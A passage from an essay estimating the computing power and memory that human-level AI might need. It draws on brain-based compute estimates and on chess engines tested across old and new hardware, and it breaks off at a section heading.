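Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

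Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences instead. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They gave each model more and more data until the amount it memorised stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

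Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits from a similar test on a different family of small models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter (a small set of parameters added to a finished model) and gives this as a lower bound because training was short. A low measurement may only reflect poor training, so the higher figures are the safer basis for a minimum size. The 2-bit figure has the advantage of counting facts a model can use to answer questions.

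| Knowledge to store | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each | Memory for the 2-bit case, at 1 byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB | 280 million | 500 million | 0.5 GB |
| 10 GB | 22 billion | 40 billion | 40 GB |
| 100 GB | 220 billion | 400 billion | 400 GB |

The RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory can hold 24 billion one-byte parameters, which store 6 GB of knowledge at 2 bits each. Byrnes considered the card's memory plenty for 10 GB of knowledge, but that would require storing knowledge more compactly than today's networks do. The measurements also imply a figure below 10 GB, because GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would hold at most 44 GB at 2 bits each, less than half of what Byrnes assumed for GPT-3.

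The required size also depends heavily on which facts count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes through the data. No person knows more than a small fraction of Wikidata, and a program could look such facts up on a disk. Ordinary compressed files waste very little space, and a home computer's one-terabyte disk could hold even the 100 GB estimate ten times over.

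Learning may need more space than storing the finished knowledge. In the 2024 corrections, Byrnes suggests that a learner keeps track of an enormous number of hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them, and that almost all turn out to be false. After training, an engineer can throw out the false ones and compress the rest. This would explain why training a large model and then shrinking it tends to work better than training a small one from the start. The sizes in the table are therefore for running a system, and training one could take a bigger machine.

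### Reading the memory fast enough

Even if the knowledge fits in memory, the processor has to fetch it. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes a second, so it could read 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, disagreed with Byrnes in the comments under his essay. During training, a graphics card uses each number it fetches from memory many times, because it processes many examples together. A single mind thinking one thought at a time uses each parameter about once per step, for one multiplication and one addition. At one byte per parameter, this is 2 FLOP per byte, while the RTX 4090 needs 82 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Cannell calculated that a model with as many connections as the brain, about 10¹⁴, would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second,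 which would take 100 of these cards.

Cannell accepted that the brain probably stores far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information, but argued that storing it compactly would make it slow to use. In computer graphics, for example, a small neural network can represent a three-dimensional scene, but finding the colour of a single point requires running the entire network. A tree or lookup table for the same scene takes far more memory but gives the colour in a few steps. Cannell argued that the brain resembles the lookup table, and that compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would increase the computation needed to use it.

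Byrnes answered that if the brain uses extra memory to save computation, it should need fewer operations per thought than a compact model like GPT-3, but he estimated that its language areas need ten times more. Cannell's numbers made the two roughly equal. Byrnes had counted 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for running GPT-3 once forwards and once backwards, but the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹², which is closer to Cannell's figure. Because the brain estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, this comparison can't settle whether the brain uses memory to save computation.

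Byrnes's other, better argument is that most knowledge seems to go unused at any given time. People often fail to recall something until they get a hint, as when someone sees that a painting resembles an old drawing only after a friend mentions the drawing. A brain that searched its whole memory at every moment wouldn't need the hint. A program organised in the same way as the brain would read only a small part of its memory at each step.

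Engineers already build language models somewhat like this. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 groups that used 8.8 per cent of their parameters at each step. These models had a capacity for facts only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. Storing 10 GB of knowledge this way would take about 52 GB at one byte per parameter, but each step would read only 4.6 GB, so a card with the RTX 4090's bandwidth could take more than 200 steps a second. Cannell's trade-off is real, but for storing facts it requires 30 per cent more memory, not a hundred times more. Nobody knows whether the same holds for reasoning or for learning on the job. Since 52 GB is more than twice what the card can hold, its memory size limits this design more than its memory speed does.

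### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist) argued that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit sets the minimum energy needed for each erasure, so it could give a minimum for intelligence only if thinking required a known number of erasures. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid almost all erasure by working reversibly, so even a known sequence of calculations does not require a fixed amount of energy.

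Some people use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how much the brain computes. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued on Metaculus that it would be surprising if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit, which would put the brain at 7 × 10¹⁹ erasures a second or more. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy sending signals along their fibres, which moves information without erasing any. A typical signal in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times *kT*, and Byrnes doubts that each one does the equivalent of millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

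Home computers also use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, enough to erase 1.6 × 10²³ bits a second at that minimum. Even if each of its 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second had to erase 300 bits, the card would use about six million times the energy that thermodynamics requires.

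## Estimates from the human brain

The brain's 20 watts would allow up to 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, but the brain probably does far less computation than that. Estimates of the actual amount matter because whatever the brain computes must be enough for human-level performance.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains this reasoning with a bridge. If the only bridge over a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to bridge the river, though a better design might use far fewer. Knowing the number of bricks doesn't teach anyone how to build the bridge. Carlsmith's estimates assume the right software, including whatever a trained network has learned, and Carlsmith warns that this software may be very hard to create. An estimate from the brain is therefore an upper bound on the computing power that the best possible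 program needs, but the programs people know how to write could need much more. The bound doesn't hold if the estimate leaves out a brain process that affects performance.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job seemed well understood. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, which gives

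100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain came to 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Later chess programs undermine this check. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at about 68 MIPS in the slowed-down runs, so the same reasoning would put the whole brain at only about 2,000 MIPS.

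The scaling factor is also uncertain. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's research gives factors from 1,000 to 1 million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain.

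The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to different lighting, anticipates motion and can signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

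### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith puts more trust in counting the signals between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and the FLOP needed for each arriving spike gives a low and a high estimate:

- **Low:** 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
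- **High:** 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per neuron per second. Carlsmith uses lower rates, mainly because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can spike. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

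One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. A more detailed model, which tracks each spike's effect as it rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, takes 40 FLOP per spike by one published estimate. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 is high enough to cover this. The model must also compute whether each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for spikes, so adding it at most doubles the total.

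The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate because learning changes the synapses themselves. Carlsmith thinks it probably falls within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. The brain also has other kinds of signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, but these are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

Some models of the brain would need much more computing power. A model that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, before counting the FLOP in each. A very detailed neural network model of a single neuron, published in 2020, could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

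Neuroscientists do not yet know which biological details matter for the brain's computation. They have had a wiring map of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

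Carlsmith's other check uses the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network that takes 10⁹ FLOP per picture needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people can. If human-level recognition takes 100 times as much computing power and uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain, then the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with the synapse count is only weak support.

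Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. More than 30 experts contributed to the research, but Carlsmith warns that the way they were chosen may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

### The case for a lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate and takes the low end at nearly every step. Byrnes traces the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treats all neurons like the large ones in the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. Byrnes instead assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, each firing at most once a second, and one FLOP per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

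Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high, because it counts the computation needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor, but this would take orders of magnitude longer because it would have to keep track of thousands of components. Similarly, someone who understood the brain's learning method could program a computer to run it directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but admits to giving no justification for that number.

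In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 million cycles a second. A programmer who wanted to imitate it exactly struggled to reach full speed on a PC running at 3 billion cycles a second. In the 1990s, less exact imitations had run the same games well on PCs running at 25 million cycles a second, 120 times slower. Copying every detail can therefore take far more computing power than is needed to run the games well. But the programmers knew which details a game could do without, and nobody knows this for the brain. The example therefore doesn't establish whether leaving out detail would cut the computing power needed to imitate the brain by a factor of 10, 100 or 10,000.

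Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that, a few years after people learn how to build a human-level system, a single RTX 4090 could run one at human speed. His main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and use larger machines instead.

Cannell also objects that the gaming card would simulate a brain more slowly than its advertised speed suggests. The card reaches that speed when it multiplies full blocks of numbers, but each neuron in the cortex connects to only some of its neighbours. Filling the gaps with zeros turns 10¹⁴ synapses into at least 10¹⁵, and Cannell assumes the card would have to update them 100 times a second. That takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards. This is a strong objection to copying the brain's wiring on a gaming card, but it is much weaker if Byrnes is right that a program can use the brain's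 methods without copying its wiring.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the hardware needed to run a detailed copy of a brain is "radically uncertain", citing a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and notes that reliable synapse counts for whole brains are still hard to obtain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a band from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The central value is 100 times Byrnes's, but the paper adopts it as a convenient unit and relies on the old range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

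### The computation in a childhood

A brain learns while it runs, so its training compute is its speed multiplied by its age. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP by age 20. An RTX 4090 is slightly slower and would need 24 years to do the same. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, using the card's peak speed.

| Estimate | Speed (FLOP/s) | RTX 4090s needed to keep up | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 |
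|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.12 | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.4 years |
| Byrnes; also Moravec, in instructions | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 | 6 × 10²² | 24 years |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 | 6 × 10²³ | 240 years |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 120 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 years |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 years |

Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for signals at synapses. If that is right and the learning method suits the card's tensor cores, running at the card's peak 8-bit speed would cut the time from 24 years to three. Cannell estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about five times Byrnes's figure for a childhood. GPT-3 was far less capable than a competent 20-year-old engineer, so either Byrnes's estimate for the brain is too low or the brain uses its computation much more efficiently.

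### How much more does training cost than running?

Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the ratio at several hundred million in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, calculating that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could then run that many copies for about a year each.

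A home computer just fast enough to run a system at human speed would take 20 years to train it if the ratio is 20, and several hundred million years if Karnofsky is right.

Karnofsky's figure comes from a forecasting model for a future system, not from measurements of an existing one. The ratio is much lower for GPT-3, which uses about 2 FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) for each of its 175 billion parameters. At ten tokens a second, a year of non-stop output takes 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 2,700 times as much. Each token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, so training was equivalent to about 900 years of reading at that speed.

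Amodei's more recent figure is closer to Karnofsky's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a powerful future AI whose training resources could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training took three months, a million copies at 10 times human speed would do 2.5 million years of human work in the same time. Five million copies at 100 times human speed would do 125 million years. These ratios are also projections, but Amodei heads Anthropic, a company that trains AI systems.

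Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has suggested that people die too young to train their brains fully. Under a common rule for language models called Chinchilla scaling, the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At ten tokens a second, that would take more than six million years, far longer than childhood could have evolved to last.

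Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. People's skills tend to level off after years of practice rather than millions of years, and the brain's memory seems much smaller than you would expect from its synapse count. The rule also comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and Byrnes sees little reason to expect the cortex to follow it.

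Cannell offers a related explanation. A brain can add synapses more easily than it can gain experience, so it benefits from a large network that learns quickly from little data. Graphics cards have limited memory but engineers have plenty of text, so they train smaller networks for longer. Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas learn from nearly a thousand times less data than GPT-3 did. If engineers could match this, training would take much less computing power relative to running the network, but the network might have to be larger and so take more computing power to run.

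### What evolution contributed

The estimate of 6 × 10²² FLOP leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate from about 2006 that all the brains that preceded modern humans performed roughly 10⁴³ operations in total. An RTX 4090 would need about 4 × 10²¹ years to perform that many.

The human genome contains only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. The genome therefore can't specify each connection separately, and most of the detail must come from growth and learning. Evolution can supply a good layout, learning rules and drives that direct attention to useful things. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could find the equivalent by trial and error. Evolution's search was blind, so the computation it took is a poor guide to how much they would need, but nobody knows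 how many training runs would fail along the way. The figure for a childhood is best read as the computation needed for one successful run when the right algorithm is already known.

### Different machines, different methods

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that a neuron's maximum firing rate is typically about 200 spikes a second. Anything a person does at a glance can therefore involve only about 100 steps in a row, and the brain compensates by doing a huge number of steps in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, so it can simulate slow parallel parts by handling them one at a time. But using many slow parts in parallel doesn't always speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists largely to cope with slow signals.

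Yudkowsky concludes that someone with enough knowledge could build a human-level mind that needs fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. The argument from speed supports this. He also argues that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. This argument is weaker, because a computer can waste energy without wasting operations. Chips also have disadvantages. For example, a graphics card has to keep fetching information from memory, while the brain stores it where it uses it. Neither side has measured how these differences balance, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could be too high or too low for a graphics card even if it is exactly right for the brain.

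Yudkowsky mainly objects to using the brain to predict how much computing power AI will need. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will use computation just as differently. How much computing power an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and a count of synapses doesn't measure that.

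The comparison with energy goes a little too far. A computer can in principle simulate neurons, so a sufficiently detailed account of the brain gives an upper bound on the computation needed, though that bound might be far above 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that such a bound exists, and believes the true minimum is lower. His criticism does show that a machine with enough computing power won't necessarily become intelligent soon. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second. They had reached that speed by 2008, but no human-level system followed. This does not show that 10¹³ operations a second is too few, because nobody had a suitable program to run.

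*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the best-known forecast based on brain figures, gives each side some support. The brain-based starting points held up reasonably well, and the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected to make them irrelevant had not appeared. The forecast's largest error was assuming that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year; the actual gain was about 200 per cent.

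## Chess engines tested on old and new computers

Nobody can test how much computing power a human-level mind needs without a program to run. Chess programs exist, so a tester can run a new one on an old computer, or an old one on a new computer, and see how well it plays. Rating lists are a poor substitute for such tests because the software and the hardware often change together. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has ranked programs since 1984, and its top rating jumped in 2008. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association seems to have introduced faster test machines at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, so the jump combines the effects of both.

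### The machine that beat Kasparov

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Hsu, who designed the chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole machine sustained 200 million, about a fifth of the chips' combined speed. An ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Hsu puts Deep Blue's speed at about 8 × 10¹² operations a second, or 8 million MIPS. This is nearly three times the figure Moravec used.

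Like Stockfish, Deep Blue searched ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning saves most of this work by dropping a move as soon as one reply refutes it. If the program tries good moves first, pruning roughly doubles the depth it can reach.

Another refinement, quiescence search, follows captures past the normal depth so that the program doesn't count the pieces halfway through an exchange. Hsu cites a measurement in which this improved play as much as searching four plies deeper, where a ply is one move by one player. Searching four plies deeper can mean examining a thousand times as many positions, but quiescence search usually examines only two to four times as many, so a program that uses it can match one without it running on much faster hardware.

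Speed alone was not enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. He was level with an earlier Deep Blue after four games, then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu thought more programming could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time adding chess knowledge instead.

### Slowing Stockfish down

For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke ran about 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and, to calibrate the ratings, a series of older engines. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of nodes it could search in a game, then used old benchmarks to convert nodes roughly to MIPS, and MIPS to the year when desktop processors reached that speed. When slowed from 100,000 MIPS to a few thousand, Stockfish still had a rating close to 3000. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level only at the speed of the 1994 desktop.

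Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, though the essay presents it as a 2020 engine. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger on modern hardware. Elo also rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, not with its square as the essay describes, so doubling the speed adds some number of points rather than quadrupling the rating.

The conversion to MIPS is also rough. In one set of benchmarks, a 150 MHz Pentium examined about 20 nodes per million instructions, and a 2017 Ryzen processor examined about 47. Comparing computers by MIPS can therefore overstate an old computer's chess search speed, relative to a new one's, by more than a factor of two.

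Hippke repeated the experiment in July 2021 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, counting nodes directly instead of using MIPS. The paper starts from a rating of 3302 that Stockfish 8 had earned against dozens of other engines on an AMD Athlon processor. At 777,000 nodes a second and 22.5 seconds a move, the Athlon examined 17.5 million nodes per move. Hippke then had Stockfish 8 play against a copy with half the time, and repeated this at lower and lower speeds.

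| Nodes per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

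To rate a real computer, one multiplies its node rate by the thinking time. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 nodes a second. At a tournament pace of 180 seconds a move, this gives

6,200 × 180 = 1,116,000 nodes,

which is close to the row for 3205, some 350 points above Kasparov. Kasparov's own rating corresponds to about 83,000 nodes a move, or 460 a second. Deep Blue examined more than 400,000 times as many.

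The same calculation gives a rating of about 3000 for a 33 MHz 386 from 1989, which examined 1,000 nodes a second. This is hard to reconcile with Hippke's conclusion that Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, three years newer than the one in the first essay. Thinking time might explain part of the difference, because the 386's rating would drop to about 2550 at 22.5 seconds a move.

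The node rates for old machines are unreliable too. The 150 MHz Pentium in the other benchmarks searched only 5,600 nodes a second, fewer than the 75 MHz Pentium here. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching node rates to years before 2000. The first PC fast enough to match Kasparov could therefore have appeared at any time between about 1989 and 1997.

Hippke puts the overhang at about ten years, because PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the same year, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list and passed the highest human rating. But the association was still testing programs on a 1,200 MHz Athlon, a processor from 2000, so the hardware gap was several years smaller than the gap in dates.

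### What a doubling of speed is worth

Chess programmers often say that doubling a computer's speed adds about 70 rating points. Deep Blue's team planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found 242 points per tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a rule from Stockfish's developers in which a gain of Δ points is equivalent to a speed-up by a factor of e^(Δ/143), or 99 points per doubling.

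Hippke's table shows that no single number describes how much halving the computation weakens an engine. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 rating points from a halving at the top of the table, but 335 from one at the bottom. The individual steps are noisy, particularly at the top, where Hippke played as few as 100 games and a difference of 14 points could easily be chance. The overall pattern is much clearer. The first four halvings together lowered the rating by 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899.

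Gains flatten at different points for different programs. The engine Houdini 3 still gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million nodes a move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at around 1 million. Stockfish 8 lost much less strength than Houdini 3 when both were limited to few nodes.

### Running the comparison both ways

Slowing a new engine down measures only part of the progress in software. Programmers write for the computers they have, so a newer program may be better mainly because it makes good use of a faster machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed two matches to separate this effect from general improvement, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well:

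- **Old hardware:** run the old engine on a computer of its own time, and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
- **New hardware:** run the new engine on a modern computer, and find how much computation the old engine needs to compete.

The match on old hardware measures progress at the task the old programmers were working on, while the match on new hardware also measures adaptation to faster machines. Christiano wanted to limit the new engine to the old computer's memory and to exclude knowledge that programmers had produced with large computers, such as tables of solved endgames.

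In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke ran Rebel 6, which was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, on modern hardware against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the rating gap could not be calculated. Hippke then rented a server and played 1,911 games, of which Rebel drew 18 and won none. These results put Rebel 941 points below Stockfish, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3630, so Rebel's rating on modern hardware was 2689, only 274 points higher than on the Pentium.

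By this measure, faster hardware accounts for 23 per cent of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern PC, and software for 77 per cent. These percentages are approximate because Hippke assumed Stockfish searched 17.5 million nodes a move, but at 1.5 million nodes a second the server could search only about 3 million in the 2.1 seconds allowed. Stockfish's rating was therefore probably a little below 3630, and Rebel's below 2689.

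Over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed more equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years. Giving the old version eight times the computation closed 189 points of the 379-point rating gap between the two versions.

Christiano used further results from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 would have won that championship with about 50 times less computing power than Fritz used. The advantage is larger at higher levels of play, where Rebel needed 16 million nodes a move to equal Stockfish 13 at 20,000, or 800 times as many. The two comparisons involve different engines, and Stockfish 13 uses a small neural network that Stockfish 8 lacks, but the advantage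 would be expected to grow in this way if newer programs are partly adapted to faster machines.

Christiano also calculated that modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning in 1995 by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware progress mattered more at the 1995 level than the 50-fold gain from software. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs improve so little on faster machines that almost no amount of computing power would get them there.

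### A modern engine on a 1995 processor

*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (Carlini, 2026) avoided converting nodes to years by using a computer from the period. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, bought a used desktop with 64 MB of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor that Intel launched in November 1995. The machine would have cost $4,000 to $5,000 new, which made it a good workstation and an expensive home computer. Language models wrote the project's code, including a tiny operating system that starts from a floppy disk.

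Carlini first ran Crafty, a competitive program from 1996, on both the Pentium Pro and a modern Ryzen 7. Carlini then added modern methods to Crafty on the old machine, including late move reductions, which search less deeply on moves that look unpromising, and a small neural network for judging positions. In a separate experiment, Carlini adapted Stockfish, at first changing only what was necessary to fit it on a 32-bit processor with 64 MB of memory, then tuning it for the Pentium Pro.

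| Program and computer | 1 second a move | 10 seconds a move | 30 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty from 1996, Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty from 1996, Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |
| Crafty with modern methods, Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, basic version, Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned, Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

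At one second a move, the modern computer alone added 615 Elo points to Crafty, and modern software alone added about 720. Carlini adds the two gains together and credits software with 54 per cent of the 1,335-point total. In a match against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware, a modern engine on the Pentium Pro won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5. That score of 86.5 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 320 Elo points.

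Thompson and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, finding that differences in computing power explain 88 per cent of the variation in chess programs' ratings, which leaves 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms. But newer programs ran on faster computers and also had better software, so some of the gains that a statistical fit attributes to computing power may have come from the software. Carlini varied the computer and the software separately, which gives much better evidence about the cause.

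*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier survey by Katja Grace, which found that software gains were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains in several fields, including chess. For chess, Grace used rating data. She estimated the rating gain expected from faster hardware and credited software with the rest, so the result depends on how many rating points each doubling of computer speed is assumed to add.

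Tuning Stockfish for the old processor added 350 points at one second a move, but only 169 at ten seconds. The basic version gained 444 points from ten times as much thinking time, so at one second a move the tuning helped about as much as a computer six times faster would have. Hippke had suspected that running Stockfish unchanged on old machines made it a few times less efficient than it could be.

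Carlini estimates a rating of 3300 under tournament conditions, but did not measure it because the games would have taken too long. The estimate starts from 3180 at 30 seconds a move and adds 70 points for each tripling of the time, up to six minutes a move, counting the opponent's thinking time. This gives about 3350, which Carlini rounds down to allow for diminishing returns.

The measurements already showed diminishing returns. Each tripling of the time added about 125 points between one and ten seconds but only 71 between ten and 30, so 3300 may be somewhat high. The conclusion holds even at 3100, the bottom of the measured range for 30 seconds, where the Elo formula gives the engine an expected score of 81 per cent against a player rated 2850.

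### How far to trust the ratings

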